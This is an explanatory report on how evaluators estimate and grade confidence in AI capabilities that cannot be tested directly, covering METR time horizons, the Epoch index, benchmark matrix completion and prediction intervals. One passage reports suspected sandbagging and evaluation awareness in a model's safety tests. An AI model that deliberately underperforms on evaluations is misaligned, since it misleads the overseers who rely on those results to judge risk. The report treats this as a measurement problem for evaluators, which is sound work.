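# Grading confidence in estimates of AI capability that cannot be measured directly

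## What is being estimated, and why a direct test can be out of reach

Evaluators of artificial intelligence try to establish what an AI system can do, such as whether it can complete a week-long software project alone or help a novice make a weapon. They can measure a capability directly by running the system on the task and scoring the result. For some tasks, nobody can run that test, or nobody has yet. Evaluators then estimate the capability from other evidence, such as the system's scores on other tests or expert judgement, and grade their confidence in the estimate. AI companies already consider such estimates when choosing safeguards, so it matters whether "high confidence" means anything and whether agreement among estimators shows that they are right.

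In March 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for risky abilities, had limited time to examine an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated its "50% time horizon" at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. The model itself usually takes much less time.

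The number comes out of a curve. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The chance of success is 50% when log t = a/b, and 80% at the shorter time where log t = (a − log 4)/b.

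To place the 50% point accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The suite introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. None ran past 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Because there are so few long tasks, and the model fails even fewer of them, the far end of the curve depends heavily on the shape METR assumed. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite.

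METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval up to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the top of that interval but said it lacked enough long tasks to rule it out, in a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Two months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Ordinary tests fail in the same way. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* observes that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so their scores do not show which is better.

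### What stands in the way of a test

A shortage of hard tasks is one obstacle among several, and they do not all hide the same amount.

Sometimes the evaluator does not have the model. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had three internal models in autumn 2026 that outperformed every public model (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR saw their scores for a report, and Anthropic then redacted the report's most important evidence. Tests of a company's public models give outsiders a lower bound on what its best model can do, but no upper bound. Retired models pose a milder version of the problem. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 older models on its enlarged suite, partly because some were no longer publicly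 available. Those models still have their old scores, but nobody can run them on the new tasks.

Other tests would be dangerous or illegal. An evaluator cannot let a volunteer build a biological weapon with a model's help to see whether the weapon works. Evaluators can still test harmless pieces of the task, such as knowledge of laboratory methods, but these tests can set only an upper limit on the model's capability. A model that fails a step the whole task requires probably cannot help with the whole task, but one that passes every harmless piece may or may not be able to. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* how developers reached this position in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they could neither show nor rule out a weapons-related risk.

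The cost of direct tests is a growing obstacle. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make, which shocked many academics in 2024, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each harder generation of tests will cost more. Having two people attempt a single 200-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled labour. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it is plausible that METR will be able to tell whether the following year's models make people ten times as productive, but not whether the horizons of those models exceed about 200 hours. Where tests had stopped giving an upper bound, Anthropic sought expert judgement rather than a measurement, asking researchers whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no.

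A test suite that is too easy for a model still gives a lower bound on its capability, and often a more informative estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines what OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored almost perfectly on the available tasks, but the evaluators could still place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. METR extended its suite in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, though those lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the uncertainty has therefore moved from the model's score to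 the task lengths used to interpret it.

Even when evaluators have access to a model and can afford the test, the score can understate the model's ability. Refusals count as failures, and so does sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with those models in November 2026. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Results on some biological tests had also slipped slightly, and Zvi worries that the model was sandbagging on them, but a small real decline in ability would look the same. When a model may be refusing or sandbagging, a success is good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat (METR checks its runs for that). A failure is ambiguous, so the test again gives only a lower bound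 on ability.

Open-ended work may have no answer key. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful. A whole set of failures is hard to attribute to one strict grader, so the result is evidence about the models, but it also reflects what these graders value. It would have been much harder to interpret if half the designs had passed. Without an answer key, the grades are judgements with their own errors, and they set no strict upper or lower bound on capability.

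Finally, the model may not exist yet. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Based on the past rate of doubling, her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. Existing models set a floor for the best that will be available later, at least if nobody withdraws them, but any estimate above that floor is an extrapolation.

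So most of these obstacles still let evaluators set a lower bound on a model's capability, but prevent them from setting an upper bound. This is a problem for safety decisions, because a developer who wants to release a model without special precautions needs an upper bound to show that the model *cannot* do the dangerous thing.

### Capability, proxies and error

In this report, a capability is what a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, including its tools, time and instructions. A capability figure means little without the task and conditions. An article written for METR reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. OpenAI's figures for its own research work also vary widely by task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October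 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software to serve models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as a refutation of the time-horizon charts. By his adjusted figures, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is real, but part of it comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the times of skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam himself cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects messier work. The two sets of numbers describe different capabilities, so an evaluator who wants to know about research inside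 a laboratory should not use the figure for tidy software tasks as the answer.

A proxy estimate uses a measurement of one thing as evidence about another. Proxy estimates of Mythos Preview's time horizon based on other test scores ranged from 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) to 87 hours in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

Even a direct score involves some inference. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from classical test theory, the simplest model in educational testing:

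observed score = true score + random error

The random error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, so averaging over enough repetitions removes it. They argue that this assumption fails for AI systems. The phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions each push the score in a consistent direction, so a realistic equation needs further terms for these systematic effects. Repeating the same test under the same conditions does not reduce these effects.

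The standard illustration of the difference between reliability and validity is a bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel estimates give the same result. The scale's reliability is high, because someone who steps on it ten times gets the same reading each time. Validity is the degree to which an estimate reflects the quantity it is supposed to reflect. The scale's validity is poor for finding out what someone weighs, but it is fine for finding out whether they have lost weight since last month, because the 2 kg error cancels when the two readings are compared.

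Time horizons behave rather like this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see what happens if its human task times are wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which measures how fast horizons grow, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all the human times by a constant shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the error would grow with task length and the slope would be wrong too.

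Correcting the human times would not answer a deeper complaint about validity. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. METR's own researchers list the differences he relies on, including automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with and little penalty for mistakes. His conclusion seems too strong, since the measure separates models over several orders of magnitude, but other evidence supports his concern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number per model that Epoch fits from many benchmarks.

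An estimator is well calibrated if the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out true about 80% of the time. The range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles should contain the truth in 60% of such forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a human about a work week. If that second-hand figure is right, the outcome is near the upper end of her range, though the comparison is not exact because METR changed its suite in the meantime. One forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts.

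A confidence grade should also convey how well founded a judgement is, because a percentage conveys only how likely the claim is. METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, shows the difference. METR builds its intervals by refitting the curve to many random resamples of its tasks and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Taken literally, the interval gives the claims "more than 8.5 hours" and "less than 55 hours" the same probability, 97.5%. But METR has tasks on both sides of 8.5 hours and watched the model attempt them. Its longest task is at most 30 hours, so the second claim depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there is no data. Results from a handful of 60-hour tasks could overturn the second claim in a week, whereas the first would probably survive.

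The work of reaching such a grade has a natural order:

1. Define the quantity: which model, which kind of task, which tools and time limit, and what success rate.
2. Estimate it, directly if possible and otherwise from a proxy.
3. Bound the error, including the systematic part that repetition does not remove.
4. Seek other estimates, preferably from people or methods that use different data.
5. Weigh their agreement. Five people who read the same faulty scale will agree perfectly.
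6. Assign a grade, and write down what later result would count against it.
7. Check the estimate when a measurement becomes possible, and keep the score.

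## Estimating a capability from a model's other scores

Evaluators who cannot run the test they want usually have the model's results on other tests. These are informative because a model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) tends to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. Subject made little difference, as the median for pairs within a category such as mathematics or coding differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs across categories.

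The 0.73 somewhat overstates how closely scores are related among models of similar age. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover a single year of releases, so an evaluator comparing this month's best models should expect a weaker relation.

### One score from many benchmarks

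The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve has the same S shape as METR's time-horizon curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

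A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing two models near 145, but nearly useless for two models at 170.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch fits all of them at once. A small example with invented numbers shows how that can work. Suppose models P and Q take benchmarks A and B:

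| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 27% | 2% |
| Model Q | 73% | 50% |

The capability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Two values can therefore be chosen freely. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and here P can likewise be set to 130 and Q to 150.

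The next step is to take the logit of each score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which undoes the S-curve and equals α(C − D). On benchmark A, the logit rises from −1 for P to +1 for Q over 20 points of capability, so A has a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 140, halfway between the two models' capabilities. On benchmark B, the logits are about −4 and 0, which gives a slope of 0.20 and a difficulty of 150.

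Suppose a third model, R, takes only benchmark A and scores 62%. The logit of that score is 0.49, so R's capability is about 144.9 and its expected score on B is 26%, which is a proxy estimate because R hasn't taken B. If R later takes B and scores 40%, that result alone would put its capability at about 148. No single capability fits both scores exactly, so the fitted value would fall between 144.9 and 148. It would be closer to 148 if the two tests are equally noisy, because one point of capability changes the score on B about twice as much as the score on A. If most other models also score higher on B than predicted, the fit would lower B's difficulty instead.

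The real fit does this for hundreds of models. Epoch AI introduced the method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, using least squares. This adjusts all the parameters to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. That version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version is Bayesian, so it yields a range of plausible values for each parameter, and the published ECI is the mean of that range. It also gives each benchmark its own level of noise.

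The ECI also depends on which scores go into it and how they are adjusted. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it also rescales the maximum where it knows that some questions are faulty. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch takes the best one, so the ECI estimates the upper end of what the model can do. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

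The fit is less reliable for new benchmarks for the same reason. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Epoch thinks the fit probably overstates how hard such benchmarks are.

The larger assumption is that one number can describe a model. Epoch says this is false but defends it as the simplest thing to try. The prediction errors show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. An evaluator who estimated Claude's coding ability from its overall score would therefore tend to underestimate it.

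### From the score to a time horizon

An ECI of 150 says nothing by itself about how long a task the model can finish. To get there, evaluators add a regression. They collect the models that have both an ECI and a measured time horizon h, fit a straight line, and read off the horizon of the new model:

ln h = β₀ + β₁ · ECI

Because the line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, each extra point of capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Epoch AI fitted the line to about 60% of the available models and checked it on the other 40%. The fitted line was ln h = 3.69C − 4.58, with h in minutes. Its coefficients apply only to the paper's own capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and not to ECI points. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours.

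On that scale, a gain of 0.19 doubles the horizon. Epoch's ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 of one another, so two models with similar capability scores can differ twofold in their predicted horizons. Likewise, an error of 0.19 in a model's score would double or halve its predicted horizon.

The line explained 85% of the variation in log horizons (an R² of 0.85). Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. The science test GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it covered only about ten models, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. Pooling many tests therefore seems to help, though the comparison is uneven because each benchmark covers a different set of models.

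Predicting time horizons from today's ECI is slightly circular, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks that go into the index. If a model has a measured horizon, its ECI already slightly reflects that measurement. The prediction for a new model without a measured horizon is not circular, but the line will look more accurate on past models than it is. Refitting the index without the benchmark being predicted fixes this.

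The same regression would work for any quantity measured on enough models. This requirement limits its use for dangerous capabilities, which may have only a handful of comparable results.

### Filling in a table of scores

Another approach predicts the missing result directly, without using an overall score. All published results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, though most cells will be empty. Matrix completion, a technique used in many film recommendation systems, estimates the empty cells from patterns in the filled ones.

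Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered such a table for 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6%, had a score. They merged near-duplicate benchmarks, such as variants of the same test, because a model's score on one would reveal its score on the other. Then they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

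Their method, BenchPress, has four steps:

1. Take the logit of every percentage score, which spreads out results near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark's column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Fit a simple formula to the known cells.
4. Use the formula to fill the empty cells, and reverse the first two steps to get ordinary scores.

The formula for model m on benchmark b is:

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

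The offsets capture how good the model is in general and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. Their product allows for a model that is better at some kinds of test than at others. To find these numbers, the computer holds the v's fixed and solves for the u's, then holds the u's fixed and solves for the v's, and repeats until the values barely change.

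Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two factors because, when they hid known scores and tried different numbers of factors, two gave the smallest error. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in each block of the table they checked that had no missing scores. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the blocks are tiny (one has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models). The first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

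In a test that hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores from the rest of the data with a median error of 4.6 points. An update with data to August 2026, covering 129 models and 253 benchmarks, had a median error of 4.4 points.

BenchPress clearly beats guessing each benchmark's median score, though on some tables that crude guess is already fairly accurate. On a table built from HELM, a public leaderboard, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for the guess. On a larger collection, the figures were 2.9 and 7.0. The median error does not reflect the size of the worst misses, and the 90% prediction intervals for BenchPress were about 27 points wide on average.

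Hiding cells at random is also an easy test because the table still contains other scores for every model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore took 27 models in order of release and predicted each one's scores from older models plus a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is too low because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, and ten scores are nearly half the total for a model with 21. For the three models with the most scores, where ten is a smaller share, the error with ten revealed was 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. Their headline result, that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.9 points, has the same flaw, and they chose the five benchmarks using the same table they then predicted.

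#### Which benchmarks resist prediction

For nearly all the benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another that ranks models in much the same way. The median correlation with the closest neighbour was 0.97, although some of these correlations rest on only five models. The ones without a close neighbour are an odd mixture:

| Benchmark | Correlation with its closest neighbour |
|---|---|
| Safety (from the OLMES suite) | 0.62 |
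| MRCR v1 (finding details in long text) | 0.68 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.79 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 0.82 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 0.85 |

A safety test is first on the list, which is awkward because evaluators most need estimates for safety. But one benchmark is weak evidence, and a safety score often measures whether a model refuses, which depends more on training choices than on ability.

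Predictions were also worse for benchmarks on which models' scores vary widely, for benchmarks with few results, and for models unlike any other in the table. Removing all other benchmarks on the same subject as the one being predicted made no detectable difference. Accuracy depends on whether some other benchmark ranks the models similarly, whatever its subject.

BenchPress's errors are partly predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to predict the size of each estimate's error from how much several prediction methods disagreed and how much data surrounded the cell. Among the fifth of estimates with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 1.8 points. Most of the useful information came from disagreement between methods. Prediction intervals averaged 27.4 points wide when based on disagreement alone, and 27.0 when based on both kinds of information.

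Developers choose which results to announce, so the published scores are not a random sample. A method that learns from those scores cannot determine whether the others are missing for a reason.

### Testing a few items

Sometimes evaluators can run the model on a few questions and use its answers to estimate its scores on many other tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, recorded the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted an item response model to the answers from 55 of the models and treated the other ten as new, repeating this for 20 random splits. They could then use a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points.

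The trick is to choose the questions well. Their model works like the ECI's equation, but for single questions, and with several abilities per model in addition to a general one. In the simple version with one ability, the information that a question provides is

α² · p · (1 − p)

where α is the question's slope and p is the chance that the model answers correctly. This is largest at p = 0.5. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right provides only about a fifth as much. So the procedure picks a question, sees the answer, updates the estimate of the model's abilities, and picks the next question accordingly. With several abilities it picks whichever question should most reduce the uncertainty in the final predictions.

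Some questions use far more tokens (word fragments) than others, so Krumdick and colleagues also divided each question's information by the number of tokens it would probably use. That cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

Asking 128 questions, eight times as many, brought the average error below 6 points. But the 112 tasks were unseen only by the new models. The other 55 models had answered every question in them, and the procedure used those answers to estimate how hard the questions were, so it could not have made predictions for a task that no model had tried. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and now dominate the frontier, though a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them.

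If evaluators can run a small part of the test they actually care about, they can do better still. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use matrix completion to predict a model's result on every question, then test the model on a random sample and correct the predictions:

estimate = mean prediction over all questions + mean of (actual − predicted) over the tested questions

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictions average 70% over 1,000 questions. The evaluators test the model on 100 of those questions, chosen at random. The predictions for those 100 average 72%, but the model scores 64%. The predictions were 8 points too high on the tested questions, so the evaluators lower their estimate for the full set from 70% to 62%.

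The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Bad predictions only make it less precise, and at worst it is about as precise as an ordinary average of the tested questions. Good predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 30%, about as much as doubling the number of tested questions would, since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The tested questions must be a random sample, however. If evaluators can test only the harmless questions, the correction may be wrong for the rest.

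### Release date, compute and Elo

A model that does not exist yet has no scores, so forecasters have to start from something they can know in advance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways of doing this. Its forecasts are now out of date, but its comparison of methods is still useful.

They started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. They then either predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-curve, or first predicted a measure of general capability and then the benchmark score from that. The measure was either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers, or PC-1, the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation among models. When they tested PC-1 by itself, they left out the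 benchmark they were trying to predict, which avoids the circularity that affects the ECI.

For the backtest they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points (strictly the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight):

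| | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a capability measure as an intermediate step improved estimates that started from the date, but using Elo this way made estimates that started from compute much worse. These differences are based on few frontier models, so the ranking of the methods is not very reliable.

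In a separate test over all the models, predicting a benchmark from scores was more accurate than predicting it from the release date alone. The error was 6.8 points using PC-1 and 8.0 using Elo, compared with 14.6 using the release date.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026, going from date to Elo to score because those data were public for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent setup and for the best setup anyone would build:

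| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified assume different setups and are 33 points apart for the same date, so anyone checking them must first decide which setup the result belongs to. A score of 70% would be far above one forecast and far below the other. The gap was already in the data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

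The forecasts also extended almost a year ahead, although some of the test periods covered only two months. The data came mostly from models that had improved through larger training runs, just as developers were starting to get gains from letting models think for longer. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for that reason. They expected models to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

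### Is the common factor really a capability?

All of these methods depend on scores rising and falling together, but the common factor may be mostly model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical procedure that extracts what the scores have in common would measure size, and the result would be mislabeled "capability".

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, analyzes scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor rose with the number of parameters in the language model, which explained 47% of the factor's variation. Kearns's alternative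 statistical model lets size influence several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and allows for measurement error. Under this alternative, the dominant factor splits into two of similar weight and a smaller third.

He is right that the general factor is partly size, but his own results suggest that size is far from all of it. After he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. He also predicted the strongest models' scores on each task from the other 18. Size alone did worse than the usual summary of the scores on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 3.56 against 1.47. If the summary were just a stand-in for size, it should not have predicted so much better.

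Kearns's own model did better again, at 1.16, but the difference from the usual summary was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His method may give a more sensible account of what the capabilities are, but it has not been shown to give better estimates.

The usual defence of the general factor is that it predicts performance. Krumdick and colleagues argue that a set of tests should be judged by how well it predicts performance on tasks outside the set, which psychologists call predictive validity. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the common factor is size, intelligence or something without a name.

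The defence works well when the target is another benchmark, but it is weaker against a second suspicion, that the common factor is partly skill at taking tests. Most benchmarks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and developers train their models on similar tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that earlier research linked the second factor in benchmark scores to how much a model had practised the kind of task being tested. Predicting one benchmark from others cannot rule out a role for test-taking skill, because a model with that skill would do well on the target too. Only results from outside benchmarks can, and those in the previous section are not reassuring, because the models with the highest ECI still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch's real tasks.

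Prediction also relies on the new model being made like the old ones. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data. The model's general scores would barely change, so an estimate of its virology ability based on those scores would be too high. If the developer instead trained the model specially in virology, the estimate would be too low. The second error is the dangerous one, and it can occur however accurate the method has been on ordinary models.

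### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what evaluators can still run and what others have already measured.

- **They can run a random part of the wanted test.** They should do so and correct the predictions with the results, as CollabEval does. This is the only method here that does not need the new model to resemble earlier ones.
- **They can run the model, but not on the wanted test.** If they have other models' answers to that test, question by question, a few dozen well-chosen questions from other tests will give a rough estimate.
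- **They have only published scores.** Matrix completion suits a percentage score on a benchmark that at least eight or so models have taken, for a model with several close relatives in the table. A latent score with a regression suits quantities such as hours. It is also the more natural choice for a model stronger than all the others, where Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that their own method is not the best tool.
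- **The model does not exist yet.** Release date is the usual starting point, preferably by way of a general capability measure. Training compute did no better in the backtest, and companies now rarely publish it.

Whichever method they choose, evaluators should first test it on past models in order of release, using only what was known at the time. Predicting randomly hidden cells in a table of scores is much easier than predicting the scores of the next frontier model.

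If nobody has measured the capability being estimated on any model, evaluators can't use any of these methods, because they have no measurements of it to fit a line or a table to. They have to ask people who know the task instead.

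## How wrong an estimate from other scores can be

Each regression in the previous section gives a single number for a new model. Evaluators can turn that number into a range by calculating a prediction interval, which should contain the new model's measured result with a stated probability, usually 95%.

### Turning the estimate into a range

For a straight line fitted to n earlier models, the interval for the logarithm of a new model's time horizon is

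ln h ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + d)

Here ln h is the value on the line, and s is the residual standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an earlier model and the line. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of models. For 14 models and a 95% interval it is 2.18. The distance term d measures how far the new model is from the earlier ones:

d = (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

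where x is the new model's capability score, x̄ is the average score of the earlier models, and the sum runs over all the earlier models.

The 1 under the root is there because models scatter around the line, and the new one will too. Collecting more data does not reduce this scatter. The 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and d reflects uncertainty about its slope. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data, so an error in the slope tilts it around that point. The tilt hardly matters near the average, but farther away it can put the line well above or below where it should be, so the interval widens. Frontier models are nearly always far from the average, where d is large.

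Take an invented case with 14 earlier models, a residual standard deviation of 0.25 in log hours, a distance term of 0.5 and an estimate of 16 hours:

2.18 × 0.25 × √(1 + 0.07 + 0.5) = 0.68

Because this is on a logarithmic scale, dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^0.68 (about 2) gives the 95% range, about 8 to 32 hours. If the new model were in the middle of the data (d = 0), the range would be 9 to 28 hours.

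Statistical software often draws a narrower band around a fitted line. That band leaves out the 1 under the root, and here it would run from 11 to 24 hours. It is a range for the average horizon of many models with this score, so evaluators who use it for a single new model will be wrong too often. Ranges made by refitting the line to random subsets of the models have the same limitation.

Even the wider interval assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the data, because the distance term accounts for error in the estimated slope but not for curvature.

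### The predictions for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published test scores for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, before METR had released a time horizon for it. At least two people used the scores to predict what METR would find.

Donahue combined publicly reported scores into a single capability number, much as Epoch does for the ECI. Mythos Preview scored 186.6, and the strongest earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 177.0. He fitted a line to 14 models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours for Mythos Preview. When he refitted the line to random subsets of the models, 90% of the predictions fell between 14.5 and 21.5 hours. For the 14 models in his published table, s is 0.17 and d is 0.28, which gives a wider 95% prediction interval of about 11 to 25 hours.

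The other prediction came from a statistical consultant who had worked with both METR and Epoch. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used an index that Anthropic calculates by Epoch's method, with its own internal benchmarks added. Anthropic published the index only as a plot, so the consultant read the values off it. The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99 and predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The prediction at 80% success was 5.5 hours.

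Anthropic later recalculated its index for the launch of Claude Opus 4.8, apparently using 11 evaluations for every model instead of 25. The consultant repeated the regression in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, and the predictions for Mythos Preview fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. The model had not changed, so the drop of about a sixth is a rough measure of how much the choice of benchmarks affects the predictions.

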